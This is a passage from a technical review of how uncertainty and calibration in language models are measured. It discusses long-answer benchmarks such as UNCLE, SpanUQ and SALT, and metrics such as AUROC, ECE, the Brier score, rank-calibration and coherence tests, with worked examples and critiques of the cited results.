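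Bakman and colleagues point out that most existing uncertainty methods don't apply directly to a claim inside a long answer. One simple method for scoring a claim samples ten more biographies and averages how strongly each supports it. Its AUROC was within 0.01 of the best method's in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Another method turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and checks whether the answers agree. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) combines agreement between samples with questions to the model about its claims.

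The way the text is split changes the labels. When Bouchard and colleagues graded the same Gemini biographies by sentence, only 46% of the sentences were right, because one false claim makes a sentence wrong. They also left subjective claims out of the claim-level test but kept every sentence. The best AUROC was 0.80 for claims and 0.68 for sentences. They conclude that errors are harder to detect at the sentence level, which is plausible, but the two figures are based on different labels.

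Splitting can also strip a claim of context. From a sentence that calls Katherine Ryan a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer, the splitter may extract "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If a method turns this into "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", the model can give five different right answers, and the disagreement makes a true claim look uncertain. This is the same problem as in the desert-animal example, but here the benchmark's own processing created it. It helps explain why the question-based method reached an AUROC of only 0.65 on these biographies, compared with 0.79 for the simple method.

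Checking claims introduces errors from both the model judges and the reference text. A true but obscure detail may be missing from the Wikipedia article, so the judge marks it as unsupported. It may also be missing from most of the sampled biographies, so methods that measure agreement between samples give it high uncertainty. Together, these omissions would bias the results in favour of such methods, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

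### UNCLE: can a model say which facts it doesn't know?

Comparing models on open-ended requests is hard because their answers may cover different facts. When asked to introduce a film, one model may express doubt about the running time while another never mentions it. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by specifying in each request which facts to cover. One request is for a paragraph on *V for Vendetta* that covers its duration, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. The benchmark has 3,932 such requests about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, with reference answers from the public database Wikidata.

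To find out which facts a model knows, Yang and colleagues ask it about each one separately, five times, and count a fact as unknown if all five answers are wrong. They then ask for the paragraph and tell the model to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of. GPT-4o sorts each fact in the paragraph into correct, incorrect or uncertain. Because the model either expresses doubt about a fact or doesn't, there is no range of scores from which to compute AUROC. The researchers instead report measures such as the share of unknown facts that the model flags as uncertain, and the share of flagged facts that are unknown.

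All ten models flagged fewer than 10% of the facts they didn't know. Four of them show the pattern (the first column follows from the paper's other scores):

| Model | Facts that are unknown | Unknown facts flagged | Flags that fall on unknown facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 23% | 0.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 1.1% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51% | 4.0% | 57.8% |

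A model that flagged facts at random would have about the same figure in the first and last columns. By that standard, only Llama-3-70B was clearly better than random at choosing which facts to flag. Qwen2-7B has the highest figure in the last column largely because it has the least factual knowledge.

Training helped Llama-3-8B flag facts it didn't know, but it also reduced how often the model stated known facts correctly. After Yang and colleagues trained it on long answers that express uncertainty, the model flagged 40.7% of the unknown facts, and 59.6% of its flags fell on unknown facts. The share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. The overall share of facts it handled well, by stating known ones correctly and flagging unknown ones, barely changed (50.7% to 51.1%).

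The benchmark counts a fact as known if the model gets it right in at least one of five attempts, which is a generous definition. A model with a one-in-five chance of answering correctly will meet it about 67% of the time. The model is then supposed to state the fact, although a careful model would express doubt. GPT-4o is also instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if the paragraph leaves it out, so a model that omits a fact without saying it is unsure scores no better than one that makes up an answer. Some reference answers are incomplete. The one for *V for Vendetta* lists only video on demand as a distribution format, although the film was shown in cinemas too. In a check of 100 samples, human annotators found that GPT-4o had mislabelled 5% of the long-form ones.

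### SpanUQ: labels from the model's own samples

*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses spans, stretches of text that each carry one piece of information. In "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", the spans are "Polish physicist", "the Nobel Prize" and "1901". Only the year is wrong, since she won the physics prize in 1903. The benchmark covers five domains: questions typed into Google, trivia, explanations requested on Reddit, biographies, and difficult examples from older hallucination tests. The training set has 272,086 spans, or about 256,000 after the researchers removed those that none of the sampled answers addressed.

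A pipeline produces the labels. The model answers a prompt once at temperature 0 and then 20 more times at temperature 1. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, splits the first answer into claims and decides whether each of the 20 samples supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The label is:

uncertainty = contradicting samples / (contradicting samples + supporting samples)

Suppose 3 samples give 1901 as the year of the prize, 12 give a different year and 5 give no year. The label for "1901" is then 12/15, or 0.8.

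This process doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a false claim that the model repeats in every sample gets a label of 0. Three co-authors checked only 200 test examples, and only to see whether the spans had sensible boundaries. In a separate study of the labels themselves, five outside annotators looked up 2,000 spans in external sources and judged each one correct or incorrect. When labels of 0.5 or more were counted as "incorrect", the pipeline's labels matched the annotators' judgments on 89.4% of the spans (a kappa of 0.618).

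The error rate rose steadily from 5.8% in the lowest fifth of the label range to 87.6% in the highest, so the labels do help predict whether a span is true. But most spans have low labels, and 8.6% of the spans labelled below 0.5 were wrong. Those errors account for about 147 of the 372 false spans, so the labels would miss roughly two in five.

The opposite mistake was less common. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 true spans with high labels and found that the samples contradicted one another in 40 of them. Two of the other five labels came from claims that were narrower or broader than those in the samples, and two came from a judge that mistook different wording for a contradiction. The fifth was ambiguous. The audit didn't cover false spans with low labels, so it can't show how often splitting and checking errors hide a mistake.

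The paper also introduces a trained probe that finds the spans and predicts their labels from the model's activations. Comparing its results on the pipeline's labels with those on the human ones shows how much the labels matter. These are the figures for Qwen3-14B:

| Method | AUROC, pipeline labels | PRR, human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpanUQ probe | 0.939 | 0.587 |
| Simpler probe, given the span boundaries | 0.881 | 0.470 |
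| SelfCheckGPT | 0.808 | 0.184 |
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 0.254 |
| P(True) | 0.526 | 0.140 |

SelfCheckGPT measures agreement with ten sampled answers. It performs far better than token entropy when the labels also come from agreement between samples, but worse when people judge the facts. The two comparisons also use different metrics, but AUROC and PRR usually rank methods similarly, so the labels are the more likely cause of the reversal. The SpanUQ probe came first in both comparisons. Rejecting the most uncertain 20% of spans cut the error rate among the rest from 18.6% to 10.5%, although a perfect uncertainty score would have removed every error.

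### SALT: long answers with only one correct form

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid both splitting and checking by model. A program generates each problem in their benchmark, SALT, together with the only acceptable answer. The main results use six tasks:

| Task | What the model has to write | Answers | Units |
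| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 148 | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value can be deduced, with its value | 400 | 8,410 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| DNA translation | The complement of a DNA string (A for T, C for G and vice versa) | 300 | 28,972 |
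| Words collection | All the words of one kind in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 |

A unit is the smallest part of an answer that means something by itself, such as one entry of a matrix. SALT compares each unit of the model's answer with the unit in the same position in the correct answer, and accepts only an identical string. If the correct entry is 135, then 13 and -135 both count as wrong. Comparing characters or tokens would give them partial credit, although neither number is any use. Grading only the whole matrix would count every correct entry as wrong because of one error. SALT can also grade lines, such as the rows of a matrix.

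The program can produce unlimited new problems, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Researchers can also change the difficulty, for example by making the matrices larger. The answers vary in length, averaging about 31 units overall but fewer than three for matrix products. Even a simple task like DNA translation can be hard to sustain. Models got an average of 37.8% of its units right, about the same as in first-order logic (39.5%) and far below code (68.0%).

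### Pooled and within-answer AUROC

Once an answer has many graded units, there are two ways to compute AUROC. *Pooled* AUROC compares every right unit with every wrong unit, whichever answers they come from. *Within-answer* AUROC compares only units of the same answer. (Amit and colleagues call them macro-AUROC and micro-AUROC.) The difference can be large, as in this example with an easy problem and a hard one:

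| Answer | Uncertainty scores of right units | Uncertainty scores of wrong units | Within-answer AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problem | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Hard problem | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.50 |

Within each answer, the scores are no better than chance. But the pooled AUROC is 0.80, with 20 of the 25 pairs in the right order, because units in the hard answer are generally both more uncertain and more often wrong. The pooled figure is useful for deciding which answer to check, but a reader who already has one of the answers needs to know which of its units are wrong, and only the within-answer figure tests that.

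### What SALT found in more than 50 models

The models range from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. For many of them, the within-answer AUROC for single units was between 0.45 and 0.7, so their confidence was often of little use for finding the errors in an answer. Pooled AUROC was significantly higher for lines than for single units, and Amit and colleagues use the line-level figure as their main measure of ranking. This choice makes the models look better, but a user who knows that a line contains an error still has to find it.

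They don't fully explain the difference. Length may contribute, because the best score for ranking was the logarithm of the sequence probability, which tends to be lower for longer lines, and longer lines also have more places where an error can occur. With exact labels, the effect of length would be a real signal rather than a shared bias, but it wouldn't help locate an error within the line.

Scores based on token probabilities did significantly better than verbalised confidence and P(True) in both ranking and calibration. Amit and colleagues did not test semantic entropy or trained probes, so the weak results for single units may not apply to those methods. Calibration also got worse as answers went on. When average token probability was used as the confidence score, the calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. Replacing each score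 with the accuracy of units with similar scores in separate data reduced the error but made ranking worse, presumably because many units then shared the same score.

Amit and colleagues report that reasoning makes models more accurate but worse at ranking their own answers by how likely they are to be right. They compared ordinary models with reasoning versions of the same size and architecture, and also prompted the ordinary models to reason step by step. Reasoning raised precision (the share of generated units that are right) by 78.2% and lowered AUROC, which measures the ranking, by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so a precision of 40% would become 71%, and an AUROC of 0.80 would become 0.61. Calibration improved, mainly because accuracy did.

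The size of the fall in AUROC is uncertain, because an appendix gives much smaller medians: about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for step-by-step prompting and 11.6% for the two together. At 5%, an AUROC of 0.80 would fall only to 0.76. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures with the 23.3%. Some of the fall may also come from how SALT measures confidence, which uses only the tokens of the final answer. A model that works out a number in its reasoning and then copies it into the answer may give the copy a probability near 1, even if the working was doubtful.

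### When one omission makes the rest wrong

Matching by position can mark correct items as wrong. Suppose a passage mentions a cat, a dog, a horse and a cow, and the model lists "cat horse cow". The only real error is the missing dog, but SALT marks "horse" and "cow" wrong because they are in the second and third places. If the model was confident about "horse", that counts as a confident mistake. This could lower AUROC for single units, and Amit and colleagues mention it as one possible reason why lines do better. The gap between lines and single units was larger in the word-listing task than in DNA translation.

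They also tried a method that aligns the two sequences and allows for skipped units. Precision rose, most noticeably in first-order logic, which confirms that such shifts happen. They kept strict matching for the main results, arguing that a correct value in the wrong row of a matrix is still a mistake. That is reasonable for matrices but less so for a list of animals. Their supporting example is also odd. If the correct sequence is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and the model writes 1, 3, they say alignment lowers precision from 50% to 40%. By their own definition, it should rise to 100%, because both generated units now match.

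Shifts could also make errors seem to spread. When 15% of the earlier units in an answer were wrong, later units were right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues edited the models' partial DNA answers and had the models generate the next unit. The edits replaced some letters without adding or removing any. Although the correct next unit depends only on the original string, introducing errors lowered the chance of getting it right by 23 percentage points on average, and correcting errors raised it by 12. The accuracy of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten units. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, even at the same level of earlier errors, but 95% of that decline came within about the first 67 units.

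### How much is an exact label worth?

An appendix to the SALT paper calculates how much wrong labels would distort AUROC. For random errors, its formula is equivalent to the one from Ielanskyi and colleagues. With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect method would get an AUROC of 0.90.

Amit and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, *e* wrong labels out of *N* can move AUROC by up to 2*e*/*N*, whatever its true value. If 10% of the labels are wrong, AUROC could therefore shift by 0.20. This limit applies only when right and wrong units are equally common. When wrong units are rare, the shift can be larger, as in the earlier example of a judge with 95% agreement. Claim-based benchmarks are closer to this second case, because most claims in a good long answer are right.

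### Do matrices and DNA strings tell us anything about prose?

The obvious objection to SALT is that people rarely ask for the complement of a DNA string. In a biography, the model chooses which facts to mention and how to word them, and its token probabilities reflect those choices as well as its knowledge. SALT leaves almost no choice of wording, which should make errors easier to detect from token probabilities, so their poor results within answers are worrying. But token probabilities may show less uncertainty when a model miscopies a letter than when it half remembers a date, in which case the methods could do better on prose.

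Amit and colleagues tested whether their ranking of confidence scores on SALT holds on two other benchmarks. At the line level, the rank correlation with AIME, a mathematics competition, was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for calibration error. The agreement was weaker for single units and depended on how they converted scores into probabilities. The agreement with MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in many subjects, was weak. However, models' accuracy on SALT correlated strongly with their accuracy on MMLU-Pro (0.84), so two benchmarks can rank models similarly by accuracy but rank confidence scores differently.

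AIME answers are whole numbers and MMLU-Pro answers are option letters, so neither comparison involves prose. A more direct test would be to compute the same confidence scores on biographies in which people had checked every claim, and see whether the ranking stayed the same.

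## What do calibration and ranking scores fail to show?

In the SALT experiments, replacing each confidence score with the accuracy of similar units reduced calibration error but made the ranking worse. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the scores are for. Scores can get a perfect result on a calibration or ranking metric and still be useless, or even harmful, for some purposes.

### Two models with the same accuracy

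To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence. If a bin holds a share *w* of all the answers, and those answers have accuracy *a* and average confidence *c*, then, summing over the bins:

ECE = Σ *w* |*a* − *c*|

The root-mean-square (RMS) version gives more weight to large gaps:

RMS calibration error = √(Σ *w* (*a* − *c*)²)

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, needs no bins. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. If an answer has a probability *t* of being right and the model reports *q*, the expected score is:

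*t*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *t*)*q*² = *t*(1 − *t*) + (*q* − *t*)²

The reported *q* affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *t*. This is why ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose the Brier score. ECE gives a model no incentive to report *t*, because a model can get an ECE of zero by always reporting its overall accuracy.

Suppose two models each get 60% of their answers right. Model A always reports a confidence of 0.60. Model B reports 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong.

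| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| B after rescaling | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

A does better on ECE and the Brier score, while B does better on AUROC. But a developer with some graded answers could discover the pattern in B's scores and fix them by changing 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0, which would make B perfect on all three metrics. Rescaling can't help A, because all its answers have the same score and would still share one afterwards.

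*Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) quotes an older argument that ranking should take priority because recalibration can improve calibration but no adjustment can improve ranking. The claim about ranking is true only of adjustments that preserve the order of the scores. For example, reversing the order of scores with an AUROC of 0.2 raises the AUROC to 0.8. Recalibration also requires graded answers to similar questions, and B's useful signal spans only 0.01, so rounding its scores to the nearest 5% would destroy that signal.

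*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) splits the Brier score into three parts. *Calibration loss* is the squared gap between a confidence level and the accuracy at that level. *Grouping loss* arises when answers with the same confidence have different probabilities of being right. *Irreducible loss* would remain even if the model reported each answer's true probability of being right.

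B's score of 0.38 is all calibration loss. A's Brier score is 0.24 whether its loss is grouping loss or irreducible loss. If 60% of A's answers are certain to be right and the rest certain to be wrong, the loss is grouping loss, and a better method could remove all of it. If every answer has a 60% chance of being right, the loss is irreducible, and no method could improve on A.

### Calibration error can mostly reflect accuracy

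If a model is almost certain of every answer, its ECE is roughly its error rate. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports accuracy, AUROC and ECE for several open models, and many of its results fit this pattern.

| Model and dataset | Error rate | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 7.5% | 0.069 | 0.773 |
| Gemma3-4B, GSM8K | 14.0% | 0.121 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3-4B, BoolQ | 15.6% | 0.149 | 0.817 |
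| Gemma3-4B, HellaSwag | 36.9% | 0.357 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 45.8% | 0.255 | 0.829 |
| Gemma3-4B, TriviaQA | 46.6% | 0.411 | 0.775 |

Qwen3-4B has a much lower ECE on GSM8K than on TriviaQA, mainly because it makes fewer mistakes on GSM8K. Its AUROC is higher on TriviaQA. The two TriviaQA rows are more informative about calibration because the models have almost the same error rate, and Qwen's ECE is still much lower. Comparing ECE between models or datasets without looking at accuracy can easily make a model seem better at knowing when it might be wrong just because it is right more often.

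### Bins and sample size

The choice of bin boundaries can change the measured calibration error. Model B's RMS calibration error is 0.39 if all its answers fall in one bin. A boundary between 0.98 and 0.99 raises it to 0.62, because the wrong answers then have their own bin, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.98. The same boundary raises ECE only from 0.39 to 0.40.

Small samples make calibration look worse than it is, as they did for multicalibration error in ProbabilityBench. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) considers a perfectly calibrated score with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its true squared calibration error is zero, but the expected measured value is about *K*/(6*n*) with *K* bins of equal width and *n* answers. Each bin contains only about *n*/*K* answers, so its accuracy differs from its average confidence by chance. With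 20 bins, the formula gives an RMS error of about 0.13 for 200 independent answers and about 0.02 for 10,000.

Wider bins reduce this noise but can hide real errors. In an artificial example by Chatterjee and Barber, a model's accuracy alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below its confidence, in 25 cycles over the range of scores. The true RMS error is 0.2, but an estimate from ten bins is at most 0.13 even with unlimited data, because opposite errors cancel within each bin. Real models are unlikely to alternate so regularly, but Chatterjee and Barber prove that no method can estimate the true error reliably for every possible pattern, however large the sample.

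Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the problem. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes adaptive bins, which are concentrated at the confidence levels where most answers fall. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also plot a smoothed version without sharp boundaries between bins.

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, uses no bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome (1 or 0), multiplies each difference by the next one, and averages the products. Neighbouring answers have almost the same confidence, so a systematic error affects both and makes the product positive. Random errors cancel on average. In tests on four sentiment classifiers, rankECE was closer than the binned estimates to a reference value from 50,000 Amazon reviews. Its basic form assumes that no two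 answers have the same confidence. Language models tend to state the same few round numbers, so benchmarks of stated confidence would need the version for ties in the paper's appendix.

### Good averages, bad subgroups

Errors can also cancel out between kinds of question, as they did for the companies whose risk of default was estimated at 70% but was really 50% for some and 90% for others. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and used the agreement between its sampled answers as the confidence score. Confidence closely matched accuracy overall, but when the researchers separated the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

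Their estimate of grouping loss barely shows this. For birth dates it was only 0.002, out of a Brier score of 0.114. The estimate is a lower bound. Grouping loss is also an average over all the answers, so a large error for a small group adds little to it. Reporting calibration for each group is more direct, though sample size is again a problem for small groups.

It is also hard to know in advance which groups to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, train a small network to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, then average the errors among neighbours. They first tested this on artificial data with one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated cluster. The overall calibration plot looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates of the local errors correlated at 0.95 with the true errors.

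When they applied the method to twelve language models on four benchmarks, calibration often varied between kinds of question, though some models had much the same bias throughout a dataset. Difficulty is one likely source of variation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

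This limits how much rescaling can improve a model like B. Standard rescaling methods apply the same correction to every answer with the same confidence. If a model reports 0.8 for history questions that it gets right 95% of the time and for medical questions that it gets right 65% of the time, no single replacement for 0.8 is right for both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's local correction worked better than the standard methods in such cases.

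### Scores that are not probabilities

ECE and the Brier score require confidence values between 0 and 1. Semantic entropy can exceed 1, and a value of 0.8 doesn't represent an 80% probability. This may be one reason why most methods based on agreement between samples have only ranking evaluations in Ou and colleagues' survey table.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, proposed *rank-calibration* as a remedy. A score is rank-calibrated if answers with higher uncertainty are always worse on average. For each answer, the method compares two shares: the share of answers that are no more uncertain than this one, and the share whose expected quality is at least as high. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average absolute difference between the two shares. (It is a different measure from rankECE, despite the similar name.)

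In practice, researchers estimate expected quality by dividing the answers into groups of equal size. Suppose five groups, from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 90%, 70%, 80%, 50% and 30%. The groups at 70% and 80% are in the wrong order. Each is one place away from where it should be, out of a possible four, so the RCE is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.10.

RCE works with scores in any range, and it doesn't require a threshold for a right answer when a grader returns a degree of quality. Huang and colleagues found that the choice of threshold can change how methods rank by AUROC. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, sequence probability had a lower AUROC than the other methods when the ROUGE-L threshold was below 0.2, but the highest when it was above 0.8. RCE still depends on the grader. For Llama-2-chat on Natural Questions at a temperature of 1, sequence probability had an RCE of 0.097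 when a grader based on embeddings measured quality and 0.211 when ROUGE-L did.

RCE also ignores how far apart the groups' accuracies are. Accuracies of 60.2%, 60.0%, 60.1%, 59.9% and 59.8% would give the same RCE of 0.10 as in the example above, although the score would be almost useless. RCE doesn't solve the problem with Model A either. Huang and colleagues prove that, when answers are either right or wrong, a rank-calibrated score is one that an order-preserving rescaling could make perfectly calibrated. Model B meets this condition, and so does Model A, which is already calibrated, so both have an RCE of zero.

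Walz and colleagues later reanalysed the same data with a measure that they call the coefficient of monotone association. When answers are either right or wrong, it equals AUROC. When quality is a matter of degree, it works like an average of the AUROCs at all possible thresholds, with most weight on thresholds near the middle of the quality ranking. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. Over 180 combinations of model, dataset, uncertainty method and grader, it was only loosely related to RCE. The two can even disagree about which method is better, as with Llama-2-chat on Natural Questions, this time at a temperature of 0.6 and with the embedding grader:

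| Method | RCE (lower is better) | Monotone association (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence probability | 0.101 | 0.576 |
| Eccentricity, a graph-based method | 0.199 | 0.610 |

Walz and colleagues consider their measure easier to interpret, and it also seems more relevant for choosing which answers to check. Rank-calibration is still useful for finding where the ranking is wrong. For example, Huang and colleagues' plot for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA shows that eccentricity gave high uncertainty to many good answers, an error that rescaling can't fix if it preserves the order.

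### Are the confidences consistent with each other?

All these metrics compare confidence with the quality of answers. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) add tests that compare a model's confidence scores with one another. They argue that confidence scores that break the rules of probability can't be used as probabilities, even if they are calibrated on average.

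Take the question of which currency the country whose national music is fado used before the euro. Answering it takes two steps: the country is Portugal, and Portugal used the escudo. The paper's coherence tests would check three things:

- The model's confidences in rival answers, such as "escudo" and "peseta", should add up to one.
- Its confidence in the full question should equal its confidence in "Portugal" multiplied by its confidence about the currency once it knows the country.
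- It should be at least as confident when the question names Portugal, because that question is easier.

Further tests check stability. Rewording a question should leave the confidence unchanged, and so should rewording an answer.

Working mainly with the reasoning model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, Matta and colleagues tested three sources of confidence: stated confidence, P(True), and the share of 16 samples that gave the same answer. They computed the sums, calibration error and AUROC on 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA, and ran the two-step test on questions from the MuSiQue dataset.

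| Measure | Stated confidence | P(True) | Share of samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance of the sum over rival answers from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average gap in the two-step test | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

Sampling-based confidence was lower for the easier question than for the full one in 31.0% of cases, compared with 4.9% for stated confidence. Rewording a question changed sampling-based confidence by an average of 0.163 and stated confidence by 0.025.

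Stated confidence does well on these tests mainly because it is nearly always close to 1. Two scores near 1 can't differ much, and their product is also near 1. It does badly on the sums because the model rated each of its answers separately and gave every one a confidence close to 1, so the total for a typical question was about six instead of one. Sampling-based confidence gets a perfect result on the sums only because shares of a sample always add up to one.

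In Matta and colleagues' main results, stated confidence had the worst calibration error of the three scores, which contradicts their claim that calibration error rewards this kind of constant near-certainty. Sampling already scored best on both calibration error and AUROC. The coherence tests also show that even the best of the three scores may not behave like a probability.

Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, is a better example for their argument. It got none of its SimpleQA answers right, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.000. The paper's other figures imply that it reported zero confidence every time, which is as uninformative as Model A's constant 0.60.

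The paper also claims that common changes to a model reduce calibration error without restoring coherence, but the evidence is more mixed. Asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step cut its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and the gap in the two-step test from 0.244 to 0.144. Only its sensitivity to rewording stayed about the same.

### What does a violation mean?

Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation can occur either because the model's beliefs are inconsistent or because the share of samples doesn't express its beliefs. They reply that either problem makes the scores unfit for uses that need real probabilities. This is a good reply for someone deciding whether to use the scores, but it doesn't support their stronger conclusion that sampling reveals incoherence in the model itself.

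The assumption that sampling expresses belief is doubtful because the share of samples that give each answer depends on the temperature. The experiment used a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Two single-token answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1 would have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 at 0.5. A model's beliefs presumably don't change with this setting, so the shares can't match them at every temperature.

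A coherent model can also fail the test if it is wrong about the first step. Suppose a model is 95% sure that fado is the national music of Spain, and certain that Spain used the peseta. It will answer "peseta" with about 95% confidence. If the question names Portugal instead, the model may answer "escudo" with 70% confidence. These beliefs are consistent, because the second question contains information that contradicts the model's earlier answer. The test still counts a violation, because it compares the confidence in the top answer to each question, even when the answers differ. The two-step test has the same weakness.

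Noise from the small number of samples probably causes some of the violations too. If the model's most common answer has a true share of 75% for both questions, the share in 16 samples will be higher for the full question about 42% of the time. If the true share is 85% for the easier question and 75% for the full one, this will still happen about 17% of the time. The paper doesn't mention any tolerance for small differences. How much of the 31.0% is noise depends on how many pairs of questions have true shares that are close together but not close to 100%.

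Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not the explanation, because increasing the number of samples from 4 to 16 lowered calibration error but raised sensitivity to rewording from 0.438 to 0.508. This check doesn't cover the test with the easier question. The rise may also be partly an artefact, because scores have more room to differ with 16 samples. The most common answer's share can then be as low as 0.06, whereas with 4 samples it is always at least 0.25. A better control would run exactly the same question twice, with 16 samples each time, and count how often the first run gives the higher confidence.

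Other models had violation rates between 14% and 40%, but the published standard errors imply that each model's rate is based on only about 14 to 40 questions. The results are good evidence that these confidence scores are inconsistent, but they don't show how much of the inconsistency is in the models' beliefs.

### Choosing a metric

The best metric depends on how someone will use the scores. Suppose checking an answer costs $1 and catches any mistake, while an uncaught mistake costs $5. Checking an answer then saves money on average if it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Model A always reports a 40% chance of error, so its user checks everything, which costs $100 per 100 answers. Model B never reports more than 2%, so its user checks nothing and loses $200 on 40 mistakes. After rescaling, B's user checks only the 40 wrong answers and pays $40.

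A is therefore the better choice for someone who has to take the scores as they come, and B for someone who can first test them on graded answers. These are the metrics that best fit some common practical questions:

| Practical question | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Which answers should a person check first? | AUROC, or PRR if quality is a matter of degree |
| Can a system treat "80%" as an 80% chance? | Calibration error, overall and for important groups, with the bins and sample size reported |
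| Which model gives the best probabilities for its own answers? | Brier score, reported alongside accuracy |
| Would rescaling make the scores usable? | AUROC first, then calibration error and Brier score on new questions after rescaling |
| Can a system multiply or compare confidences from related questions? | Coherence tests, with repeated runs to measure noise |
| Does using the scores save money or prevent harm? | The total cost of checks and mistakes at the cut-off that the system will use |

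*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the practical value of an agent's confidence depends on the action it guides, such as looking something up or asking for clarification. A high AUROC is of little use if the agent proceeds even when its confidence is low, or if the lookup returns the same mistake.

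## What makes results comparable across methods, models and tasks?

Two research teams can use the same metric and still get results that aren't comparable. If one reports an AUROC of 0.80 and the other 0.75, the gap may come from their uncertainty methods, but it may also come from the prompts, the number of samples, the mix of questions or the accuracy of the models.

### A common code base

LM-Polygraph, an open-source library first released in 2023, runs many uncertainty methods through shared code, so differences in results can't come from teams having programmed the same method differently. Vashurin and colleagues extended it into a benchmark with eleven tasks. Four are question answering (including multiple-choice questions and school mathematics), two are translation and one is news summarisation. In the other four, models write biographies in English, Chinese, Arabic or Russian,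 and the benchmark tests uncertainty scores for individual claims.

These are the PRR values for five methods, averaged over two base models and grouped by answer length. AlignScore measured answer quality.

| Method | Computing cost | 1–2 characters | 25–85 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence probability | Low | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | High | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
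| SAR | High | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Deg | High | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | Medium | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.03 |

SAR combines token probabilities with agreement between samples and gives less weight to tokens that matter little for the meaning. Vashurin and colleagues recommend methods based on token probabilities for short answers, because they need little compute and work about as well as sampling. For long answers, they recommend methods that compare samples.

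Answer length may not be the only cause of this pattern, because length also differs between tasks. An answer of one or two characters is usually an option letter, while many of the longest answers are worked solutions to mathematics problems. Results also depend on the kind of model. P(True) was usually no better than random for these two base models, perhaps because they are small. With instruction-tuned models, verbalised confidence did better than the other methods on multiple-choice questions but worse than agreement between samples on trivia and on questions about conversations.

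The library can also put the scores of different methods on one scale. Vashurin and colleagues use a separate set of graded answers to replace each raw score with the average quality of answers that have similar scores. If answers with a semantic entropy near 1.09 have an average quality of 0.4, a new answer with that entropy gets a confidence of 0.4. One version groups the scores into bins and averages within each, which can change the order of the answers and therefore the PRR. The version they recommend preserves the order by fitting a curve that always falls as uncertainty rises. For almost all methods, its scores were better calibrated than raw scores rescaled to fit between 0 and 1.

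### What to hold fixed when comparing methods

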